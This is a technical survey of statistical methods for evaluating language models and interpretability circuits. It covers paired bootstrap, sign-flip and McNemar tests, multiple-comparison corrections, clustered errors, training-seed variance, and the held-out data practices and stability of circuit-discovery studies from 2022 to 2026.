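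Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a paired bootstrap in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned a small reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and compared it with the original on 200 test prompts, with eight responses per prompt from each model. They averaged the eight judgements for each prompt and drew 5,000 samples of 200 prompts, keeping all the responses to a prompt together. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the fall of 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

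### Bootstrap tails and sign flips

Researchers often derive a p-value from the bootstrap by counting how many of the averages fall on the far side of zero. Latif and colleagues double the smaller tail:

$$p_{\text{boot}} = \min\{1,\; 2 \min(\text{share of averages} \le 0,\; \text{share of averages} \ge 0)\}$$

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. The bootstrap averages centre on the observed difference rather than zero, so Latif and colleagues call their figure a tail probability and distinguish it from the result of an exact randomisation test.

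Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues corrected for the shift by counting the draws in which the difference was more than twice the observed one. These draws would still exceed the observed difference if it were subtracted from every draw to centre them on zero. If the draws are symmetric around the observed difference, about as many fall below zero.

A sign-flip test assumes that the two conditions are interchangeable on every prompt. Swapping their labels turns the difference $d_i$ into $-d_i$, so under this assumption both values are equally likely. The researcher flips the sign of each difference with probability one half, averages the results, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average. This is a permutation test that swaps scores only within a prompt, because shuffling them between prompts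 would break the pairs.

The two methods can disagree sharply on small samples. Suppose all five prompts in an experiment show a positive difference. Every bootstrap draw then has a positive average, so the tail probability is zero however small the differences are. A sign-flip test has only $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs. Two of them, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the result, so the p-value is $2/32 \approx 0.06$. The sign-flip result is more trustworthy, since five prompts can't provide strong evidence under this test. With 200 prompts, the two methods usually give similar results.

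A sign-flip test assumes that the two conditions are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than an average difference of zero. An ablation might hurt performance slightly on most prompts and help a lot on a few, so the differences average zero but are lopsided. The test's error rate is then only approximate.

Both methods also have limited resolution. A two-sided bootstrap tail probability can change only in steps of $2/B$, or 0.0004 with 5,000 draws. When Latif and colleagues compared their full method with a version that lacked one component, one of 5,000 draws fell on the wrong side of zero. That gives 0.0004, which they report as "< 0.001". They never report a value of zero. For random sign flips, researchers usually add 1 to both the number of flips with a result at least as extreme as the observed one and the total number of flips, because the observed signs are one of the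 possible arrangements. The smallest p-value from 5,000 flips is then 1/5,001.

More draws make the p-value more precise but add no evidence about the model. With too few, a borderline result can depend on the seed. A tail probability near 0.05 from 5,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.004, so another seed could put it on the other side of 0.05. Results can also depend on the order of the calculations. Latif and colleagues use one generator, with seed 0, for a series of intervals, so reproducing their exact values requires computing the intervals in the same order.

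### Yes-or-no outcomes and several comparisons

Some experiments record only whether the model answered each prompt correctly. The difference on a prompt is then 1, 0 or −1, and prompts on which the two conditions agree contribute nothing to it. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose the model is right only in the first condition on $b$ prompts and only in the second on $c$. If the conditions are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the exact two-sided p-value is

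$$p = \min\left\{1,\; 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\, 2^{-(b+c)}\right\}$$

This is the sign-flip test for yes-or-no data, since flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing.

Latif and colleagues used a paired test to check whether a standard reinforcement-learning method had made their model worse at mathematics. The original model solved 186 of 200 problems and the retrained one solved 176. Exactly one of the two models was correct on 22 problems, the original on 16 and the retrained model on 6. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.052, while an unpaired test on the totals gave 0.088.

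Near the usual threshold of 0.05, the choice of test can determine whether a result counts as significant. In another experiment, Latif and colleagues switched a model's "thinking" mode on and off and compared its answers to 1,626 harmful requests. Unsafe answers were 1.72 percentage points more common with thinking on. The 95 percent bootstrap interval, 0.06 to 3.44, excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.0535. Both calculations are valid, but the bootstrap interval is approximate, and the exact test is slightly cautious because its p-value can take only certain values. Choosing the test in advance prevents researchers from picking between the two after seeing the results.

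That comparison was one of six. If there were no true differences, six independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 26 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for every test to $0.05/6 = 0.0083$. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to reject more hypotheses with the same protection against any false positive. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that comparison and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

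Four of the six p-values were below 0.001, and the others were 0.0090 and 0.0535. Latif and colleagues used Bonferroni, so two comparisons failed. With Holm's procedure, the first four pass, and 0.0090 then only has to be below $0.05/2 = 0.025$, so it passes too, but 0.0535 still fails.

Holm's procedure doesn't require independent tests, which is useful when several comparisons share the same prompts. The correction must count every test that was run, so a researcher who tries 20 metrics and reports three has to correct for 20. The procedure doesn't change the estimates, so it can't correct an inflated effect size.

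Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) made many more comparisons in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, a study of search models for mathematics problems. These included 66 bootstraps over test queries, and they applied no correction. They wrote down their predictions and set the thresholds for judging them in advance, and treated everything else as exploratory. This is reasonable if readers don't take the exploratory p-values as evidence of significance.

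### What counts as one observation

The calculations so far assume independent prompts, but prompts from the same template or source text often give similar results. Suppose that the 200 prompts in the earlier example come from 10 templates, 20 from each, and that the differences on two prompts from the same template correlate at 0.2. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.2 = 4.8$$

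and the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.098. The difference of 0.15 nats is back to 1.5 standard errors, so the shared templates have cancelled the gain from pairing.

To allow for this in a bootstrap, the researcher draws whole templates. Each draw takes 10 templates with replacement and includes all 20 prompts from each. Miller gives a corresponding formula, which social scientists developed for grouped data. Applied to paired differences, it is

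$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If they mostly have the same sign, the sum is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real test scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on another reading test. These ratios are for one model's scores and might be smaller for paired differences, because pairing also removes any difficulty that affects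 a whole passage equally in both conditions.

With only 10 templates, even a clustered standard error is rough, because it estimates the variation between templates from 10 values. Writing more templates helps more than adding new names to the old ones. If the 200 prompts came from 100 templates, two from each, the factor would be 1.2 instead of 4.8. The right unit also depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that a circuit works on these 10 templates can draw prompts within each template, but one who makes a claim about the task in general has to allow for templates that nobody has written.

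Repeated measurements of the same item belong together for the same reason. Latif and colleagues had 1,600 judgements of each model but only 200 prompts, so they drew prompts rather than individual judgements. Collecting more responses to each prompt reduces the noise from the model's random sampling but not the variation between prompts.

The number of trials can be even more misleading when the trials come from a few sources. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, studied how models change when they train on two data sources in opposite orders. A correction calculated from the two sources closed more of the resulting gap than a random correction in 316 of 360 trials. The trials came from only 12 pairs of sources, so they are weaker evidence than 360 independent trials would be, and Sweeney treats the count as a sign of consistency within the pairs. The median trial favoured the calculated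 correction in all 12 pairs, but some pairs share a source, so Sweeney doesn't derive a significance level from that result either.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation included in the draws. If the researcher holds the chosen heads fixed and bootstraps the same prompts used to rank them, the draws centre on an average that selection bias has already inflated. For the top five of the 144 heads with no true effect, the interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.31 nats, which is narrow and well above the true value of zero.

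A paired comparison with five random heads on those prompts would do no better. Its interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.34 if the heads' errors are independent. Some later studies of circuit stability repeat the ranking in every draw, which shows how much the list of heads varies but doesn't by itself remove the bias.

An interval from a separate test set can have a milder form of this problem. Latif and colleagues never trained on their 200 test prompts, but they acknowledge that they had checked earlier exploratory runs on those prompts. Their intervals don't account for any influence those checks had on the final method, and the researchers call for confirmation on an independent test set.

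Drawing prompts also leaves out variation from training. Habibullah and colleagues trained models to find a reworded version of a given mathematics problem in a large collection. They compared two sets of instructions for the language model that wrote the training examples. The score was the percentage of 15,000 queries for which the search model ranked the correct document first.

| Training seed | Difference between the two sets of instructions, in points | 95 percent paired bootstrap interval over queries |
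|---|---|---|
| 42 | −2.19 | −2.89 to −1.48 |
| 44 | +1.41 | +0.75 to +2.09 |

The two intervals taken separately would have supported confident but opposite claims. A third seed gave a difference of −0.26, and Habibullah and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell the two sets of instructions apart.

Both intervals are calculated correctly, but each describes only how much the difference between two particular trained models might vary with other queries. A claim about the instructions also has to allow for how that difference would vary if the models were trained again. The three differences have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, five times the standard error of roughly 0.36 implied by each interval over queries. Adding queries would reduce only the smaller of these two uncertainties.

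Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this situation in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 versions of the language model BERT with the same procedure but different seeds. The results form a table with one row for each seed and one column for each test example. Each bootstrap draw samples rows and columns with replacement, then averages the cells where they meet. If both conditions start from the same trained models, the two results for each seed stay together, just as the two results for each prompt do. If each condition has its own trained models, the researcher draws seeds for each condition separately.

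With $S$ seeds and $n$ examples, the variance of the average difference is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{example}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{Sn}$$

where the last term covers differences that depend on the particular combination of seed and example. With a single seed, the first term is at its largest, and the researcher has no way to estimate it.

Habibullah and colleagues used a similar nested bootstrap for their main results, with eight training seeds. One method's lead over another was 35.59 points smaller on real duplicate problems than on the benchmark. Redrawing only the seeds gave an interval of 32.57 to 38.32 for this difference. The interval was about twice as wide, from 29.51 to 41.47, when they also redrew the queries, keeping related duplicates together.

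A few seeds provide only weak evidence, even when their results agree. A two-sided sign-flip test on three seeds can't give a p-value below $2/8 = 0.25$. In another comparison, Habibullah and colleagues found differences of 1.48, 4.34 and 3.61 points, all in the direction they had predicted. When they took the noise level from a model with eight seeds, the average difference was 6.3 standard errors from zero. A t-test on the three differences gave a one-sided p-value of 0.034. This is much weaker evidence, but the test doesn't assume that both models are equally noisy.

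Whether a circuit study needs several training seeds depends on its claim. A claim about GPT-2 small concerns one published set of weights, so redrawing the prompts is enough. A claim that transformers of this size generally learn a certain circuit requires several independently trained models, and thousands of prompts can't make up for having only two or three models.

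## How the first circuit studies found and tested their circuits, 2022 to 2024

Data splitting and paired tests were already decades old when researchers published the first circuits in language models, but most of the papers describe a single source of prompts for both the search and the final measurement. Sharing a source probably inflated the main results very little, because the strongest effects were much larger than the noise. Later doubts about the numbers had more to do with how researchers defined and averaged faithfulness.

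### Which prompts served which step

Wang and colleagues studied the two-name sentences in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested the same model on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a two-layer model performs induction, which is repeating an earlier continuation, so that a second "N" in a text about Nathan leads to "athan". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits and tried it on all three tasks and some others. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for attention heads whose activations separate true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations to make a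 model more truthful.

| Study | Data for finding components | Final measurement | Separate data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sentences from 15 templates, more than 200 pairs per average | Faithfulness on sentences from the same generator | The paper describes no split |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 100,000 web texts | Share of the induction effect explained on web texts | The paper describes no separate test set |
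| Hanna and colleagues | 490 sentences from one template | Faithfulness on 10,000 sentences from the same template | Unclear |
| Conmy and colleagues | 50 two-name sentences, 100 year sentences, 40 text sequences for induction | Agreement with published circuits and, for induction, closeness to the full model | Yes for the induction results |
| Li and colleagues | Four fifths of the question-answer pairs to train classifiers, one fifth to rank heads | Truthfulness of generated answers | Yes for training and ranking |

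The clearest example of selection in the study by Wang and colleagues is the choice of eight "backup" heads, which take over when the three name-copying heads are missing. The researchers knocked out those three and measured each remaining head's direct influence on the logit difference. They kept eight heads whose influence exceeded 2 percent and that belonged to no other group. They called this choice arbitrary and reported that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit. The 87 percent faithfulness is for a circuit that includes these eight heads.

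The web texts that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used were "held-out" in that the model had not trained on them, but the researchers used the same texts to improve their explanation. Their first set of paths explained 28.2 percent of the effect of two induction heads. They inspected attention patterns and badly predicted tokens, then added paths in three revisions that raised the figure to 48.6, 55.2 and 73.5 percent. Three revisions could hardly have fitted chance features of a sample with 300 tokens from each of 100,000 texts, but setting aside half of the texts would have shown this directly and taken almost no extra work.

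Hanna and colleagues used the smaller set for the search to save computing time. They don't say whether the 490 sentences were among the 10,000, but any overlap can't matter much, because it would be at most about 5 percent of the test. On the larger set they measured the total probability of years above the start year minus that of the other years. The full model scored 81.7 percent and the circuit 72.7, or 89 percent of the full score (they give 89.5). This is close to a held-out result for new nouns and years, but the sentences otherwise all have the same wording.

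They therefore tried the circuit on other wordings. It recovered 98.8 percent of the full model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, 88.9 percent on price ranges and 67.8 percent on lists of rising years. For the lists, they searched again and found that GPT-2 small also used two more attention heads and another MLP layer, a part that processes each token position separately. With these additions the score rose to 90.3 percent. This is a less independent test than the 67.8 percent score, which came from trying the original circuit on a new task, because they used that same task to choose the additions.

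Conmy and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the output and tries to remove one connection at a time, replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt. It drops the connection for good if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without that connection. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. On the greater-than task, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

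That agreement is limited evidence, because two searches on the same kind of prompt can both pick up a feature of those prompts. The 100 sentences about years were a random sample from the dataset of Hanna and colleagues, and the 50 two-name sentences used one of Wang and colleagues' templates. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the published circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

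Conmy and colleagues ran the search methods on networks with scrambled weights, a useful control for false discoveries. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had similarly run their brain analysis on random numbers. All the methods came closer to the full model on the trained network than on scrambled ones, but two rival methods could also improve their scores on the scrambled networks. They took this as a sign that those two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

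Li and colleagues came closest to a standard machine-learning split. They trained a classifier on each head's activations, using 80 percent of 5,918 question-answer pairs, and ranked the heads by accuracy on the rest. The best head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3 percent. Chance can't explain that accuracy, because the best of the model's 1,024 heads would score about 55 percent if none carried any information and the pairs were independent.

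Still, the ranking pairs are a discovery set, so the accuracy of the top heads on those pairs is slightly too high. The main result is how truthful the model's written answers are after the intervention. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, truthfulness rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that supplied the pairs. The researchers also found smaller gains on three benchmarks with different kinds of data, which a lucky draw of TruthfulQA questions wouldn't explain.

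### How much inflation to expect

The early practice is defensible. Wang and colleagues' generator combines 15 templates, two name orders and 100 first names, which gives 297,000 sentences before counting places and objects. Researchers with such a generator can reduce chance variation as far as they like by using more prompts. Components that play no part in a behaviour may also add very little noise, since removing them hardly changes the output on any prompt. The 144 heads in the earlier example were different, because each head's effect varied widely between prompts despite averaging zero.

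The shrinkage formula also suggests little inflation for the two-name circuit. To check that every head was necessary, Wang and colleagues removed it from the circuit together with a chosen set of other heads, and measured how much its own removal changed the logit difference. The 26 changes range from 0.04 to 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The paper doesn't report how much they vary between prompts. If the standard deviation between prompts is 1 and each average covers 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.07 and the shrinkage factor is

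$$\frac{0.36^2 - 0.07^2}{0.36^2} \approx 0.96$$

The largest change would fall from 1.30 to about 1.27 on new prompts. This estimate is rough because the researchers had already selected these heads and chose which others to remove with each one. But the noise would have to be many times larger to explain the effects of the strongest heads.

The two weakest of the eight backup heads changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1 percent of the full model's 3.56. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so noise in either direction counts as an effect. Under the same assumptions, a head with an average effect of zero would score about 0.06. The two heads may still contribute if their effects vary much less between prompts than assumed, but the published averages can't show this.

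Selection is also a greater concern in an automated search. With independent errors and no true effects, the best of 32,000 connections would score about 4.1 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.6 for the best of 144 heads. Using 50 prompts instead of 200 doubles each standard error. At a threshold of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm recovered nine heads for the two-name task, all of them in Wang and colleagues' circuit. At about 0.004, it kept 443 connections, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Testing the connections from those heads on an evaluation set would help to show whether they are real contributions that the manual search missed or passed the threshold by chance.

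Selection can also make a circuit look worse. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model as differently as possible. They ran the search ten times and kept the five groups with the largest gaps. The largest was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. This figure is probably a little too high because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements, but the noise is too small to explain most of it. The circuit therefore lacks something that the full model uses.

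Much of this work was exploratory, and the researchers often presented it that way. Wang and colleagues listed checks that they left out for lack of time. They also tested some of their conclusions on new kinds of input. On repeated sequences of random tokens, several heads had the attention patterns expected from their roles in the circuit. Because the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, they predicted that a second mention of the correct name would confuse the model. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong predictions from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Adding a sentence about the other name instead lowered it to 0.4 percent.

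This prediction was a stronger test than another thousand sentences from the generator, which would have had new names but the same 15 templates. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the confusing sentences without knowing the circuit. The result therefore supports their account of how the model detects repeated names, but not the exact list of 26 heads.

### What the 87 percent measures

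Miller and colleagues found that this score is sensitive to the method used to compute it. That would still be true if Wang and colleagues had used separate prompts, because a new set would give about the same score with the same formula and ablation.

Averaging before dividing gives a different score from averaging afterwards because the two methods weight the prompts differently. Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$, $c_i$ the circuit's, and $r_i = c_i/m_i$ the share that the circuit recovers on that prompt. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

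$$\frac{\bar c}{\bar m} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, r_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

This is an average of the ratios $r_i$ that gives more weight to prompts on which the full model is more confident. Averaging them directly gives every prompt equal weight, but a few prompts can then dominate the result. For example, a prompt scores 1,000 percent if the full model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1. In the 0.7 percent of sentences where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name, $m_i$ is negative, so a circuit that chooses the right name gets a negative score.

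The two name orders raise a similar problem. If the circuit recovers more of the behaviour in one order than in the other, the overall figure depends on how many sentences in each order the dataset contains, and the 87 percent may not describe either order well.

The score also depends on which partner sentences supply the replacement activations, because Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. With 200 partner sentences, each of the 15 templates would have about 13. An average over 13 sentences still varies about 28 percent as much as activations from a single sentence ($1/\sqrt{13}$), so it retains traces of the particular names in the sample. Using more partner sentences reduces this variation.

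Separate prompt sets, fixed seeds and paired tests don't show whether an ablation should replace activations with averages or zeros. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Two researchers who choose different ablations can therefore report different scores for the same circuit without either making a mistake.

Conmy and colleagues remeasured both circuits and found that each recovered less of the full model's score than previously measured. They rebuilt the two-name circuit as 1,041 connections, which gave a logit difference of 3.24, or 79 percent of the full model's 4.11. They used 50 sentences from one template, and their usual method takes replacement activations from individual partner prompts instead of averages. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop from 87 percent. On their sample, the greater-than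 circuit scored 72 percent and the full model 84 percent, a ratio of 86 percent instead of 89.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that make the correct name less likely. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it 97 percent faithful, while the complete circuit's was 0.46 away. But the smaller circuit lacked the full model's redundancy, and it lost much more of the behaviour than the full model did when the researchers removed random groups of heads.

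### What an average can hide

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that errors on different prompts can cancel, and name Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure as an example. That measure takes the difference between two averages, which can be much smaller than the average size of the difference on individual prompts:

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - c_i)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - c_i|$$

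A circuit that scores 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would have a difference of zero by the first measure and 2 by the second. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the second kind of measure and suggest that, when rare failures matter, researchers look at the largest error.

Even without cancellation, an average effect may come from only some of the prompts. Suppose the full model has the same logit difference on all 15 templates. A circuit would then have a faithfulness of 87 percent if it reproduced the behaviour perfectly on 13 templates and failed completely on the other two, or if it recovered 87 percent of the behaviour on every prompt. Nothing suggests that Wang and colleagues' circuit fails completely on some templates, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

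In their induction study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found what their explanation lacked by breaking down its average result. Before the final revision, their paths explained about 76 percent of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46 percent on less common tokens that had already occurred in the text. One of the two heads was also raising the probability of tokens that had occurred earlier, even without a matching sequence before them. Adding the paths for this second behaviour raised the average to its final value of 73.5 percent.

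Looking for the worst group after seeing the results brings back selection bias. If a circuit works equally well on 30 combinations of template and name order, the lowest of the 30 scores will still be about two standard errors below the average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the groups beforehand or checking a low-scoring group on new prompts.

### Testing a finished circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into statistical hypotheses. Under their criteria, a circuit must preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour must be localised in the circuit, and the circuit must have no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues had measured similar properties but not tested whether chance could explain the results.

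Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six circuits from earlier papers. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, met the criteria, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The synthetic circuits are a valuable check on the tests because the right answer is known. If they had failed too, a discovered circuit's failure might only have shown that the tests were too strict.

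A test of exact equality can still reject a useful circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovers most of the full model's behaviour but falls 0.46 short of it. If this gap has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its mean is 6.5 standard errors from zero with 200 prompts and about 21 with 2,000. The test would reject the circuit in both cases. With enough prompts, almost any approximate circuit will fail, so readers also need to know the size of the gap.

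Tests of this kind take the circuit as given, so their p-values are valid only on prompts that were not used to find it. For most of these tasks, a generator could easily produce such prompts. Testing on new prompts would not show whether a second search would find the same circuit. Later studies of circuit stability measured this directly.

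## Benchmarks with held-out data and studies of unstable circuits, 2025 to mid-2026

Each early circuit paper used its own prompts, partner prompts and faithfulness score, which made it hard to compare methods for finding circuits. In 2025, researchers released a shared benchmark with fixed data, fixed scoring methods and a secret test set. Others began to repeat whole circuit searches and found that the resulting circuits often differed.

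### A benchmark with a private test set

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks: the two-name sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Researchers find circuits on a training set and tune their methods on a validation set. They can check their progress on a public test set, but for the final score they upload their circuits and the organisers test them on a private set that the researchers never see.

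The private set stops researchers from choosing components on the final test prompts or studying the prompts where their method fails. For the two-name task, it also has names and objects that aren't in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should score worse. It can't fully prevent the overfitting to held-out data that Dwork and colleagues described, since a group could still submit many versions and report the best.

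Each prompt also has fixed partner prompts, so two groups can't get different scores merely because they chose different replacement activations. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the partner's, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. This depends on the size of the circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. They then compute two areas, with $k$ as the share of connections in the circuit:

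$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher values are better for the first, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), while the second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is best at zero. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 over half the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half, the CPR is 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, but the CMD is 0.2. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can also raise the CPR far above 1.

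With these scores, researchers don't have to justify choosing a single cut-off. But the integrals run over $k$ on a linear scale, so circuits with more than a fifth of the model's connections take up 80 percent of the range. Most published circuits are much smaller. The two-name circuit, as Conmy and colleagues rebuilt it, has about 3 percent of the model's connections.

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

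The benchmark compares methods, and a method can score well even if it returns a different circuit each time. Méloux and colleagues developed their statistical view of circuits further in a version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They start from the effect $S(e, x, x')$ of replacing the activation of connection $e$ on prompt $x$ with its activation on the partner $x'$. What researchers want to know is the average over all the prompts that count as the task, which they estimate from a sample of $n$ pairs:

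$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\,[S(e, x, x')] \qquad\qquad \hat S_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i)$$

A selection rule then turns the sample means into a circuit. The rule has settings, such as a cut-off or a maximum size, so the circuit depends on the model, the sample and the settings. The rule can also magnify small errors, because a slight change in score can move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

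The usual measure of how much two circuits $A$ and $B$ have in common is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of ten connections each share seven, they have 13 distinct connections in total, so the index is $7/13 = 0.54$. This is lower than the 70% of each circuit's connections that the other also contains.

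Borderline connections can make the overlap between two circuits low even when every search finds all the strong connections. If ten strong connections always enter the circuit and 20 others lie exactly at the cut-off, so that each enters half the time, a circuit has 20 connections on average. Two circuits then share the ten strong connections and about five of the others, out of about 25 that appear in at least one of them, which gives an index of about 0.6.

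### Repeating the search 100 times

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, the newer Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the two-name sentences, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets and reran the whole search on each.

The researchers searched for circuits with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect instead of patching thousands of connections one by one. The gradients measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in an activation. The researchers also ran EAP-IG on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They measured the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

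| What varied between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error | Jaccard index without agreement task | Circuit error without agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The last two columns average the published results for five combinations of model and task. They allow a fairer comparison, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

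Two circuits of equal size with the average index of 0.561 share about 72 percent of their connections. Values ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-trained Llama on greater-than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on agreement. Stable circuits could still match the full model poorly. On the agreement task, the Llama circuits had overlaps of 0.66 and 0.69 but disagreed with the full model on at least 75 percent of prompts.

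New datasets gave more similar circuits than bootstrap samples, which is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same kind and size. The mean error for the basic Llama model on the two-name task also differed, at 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. The original data probably differed from the new datasets in size or content, so the figure of 0.561 may partly reflect those particular datasets.

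Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. A single threshold is hard to apply to circuits of different sizes. Some of their circuits had only seven connections, and replacing one lowers the index to $6/8 = 0.75$. Large circuits overlap by chance, and two random circuits that each contain 30 percent of a model's connections have an index of about 0.18.

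The search settings mattered even more than the sample. When the researchers varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, 330 searches selected 464 different connections, only seven of which appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. For the instruction-trained Llama, two configurations gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits had almost the same error, at 0.19 and 0.20.

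### Which differences better methods can remove

Some of this variation comes from the approximation in EAP-IG. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement called CEAP. Both methods move the input from the partner prompt to the original in $K$ small steps and record the activation $a_k$ and the gradient $g_k$ at each step. They differ in how they combine the steps:

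$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 5. EAP-IG averages the gradients and gives a score of 3. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step, which gives $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$. The gradient of 5 applied to only a tenth of the movement, so 1.4 is closer to the true effect. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the size of their patching effects, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

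The experiment compared circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts per dataset, separately for each template. Circuits from different samples overlapped more with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about as much, and the two methods' circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour about equally well. CEAP reduces only the noise from the approximation. The exact effects also vary between prompts, and reducing that error takes more prompts.

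Rephrasing is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with a lot of overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The researchers infer that different templates activate different circuits, and they doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for a task, since people can express it in countless ways.

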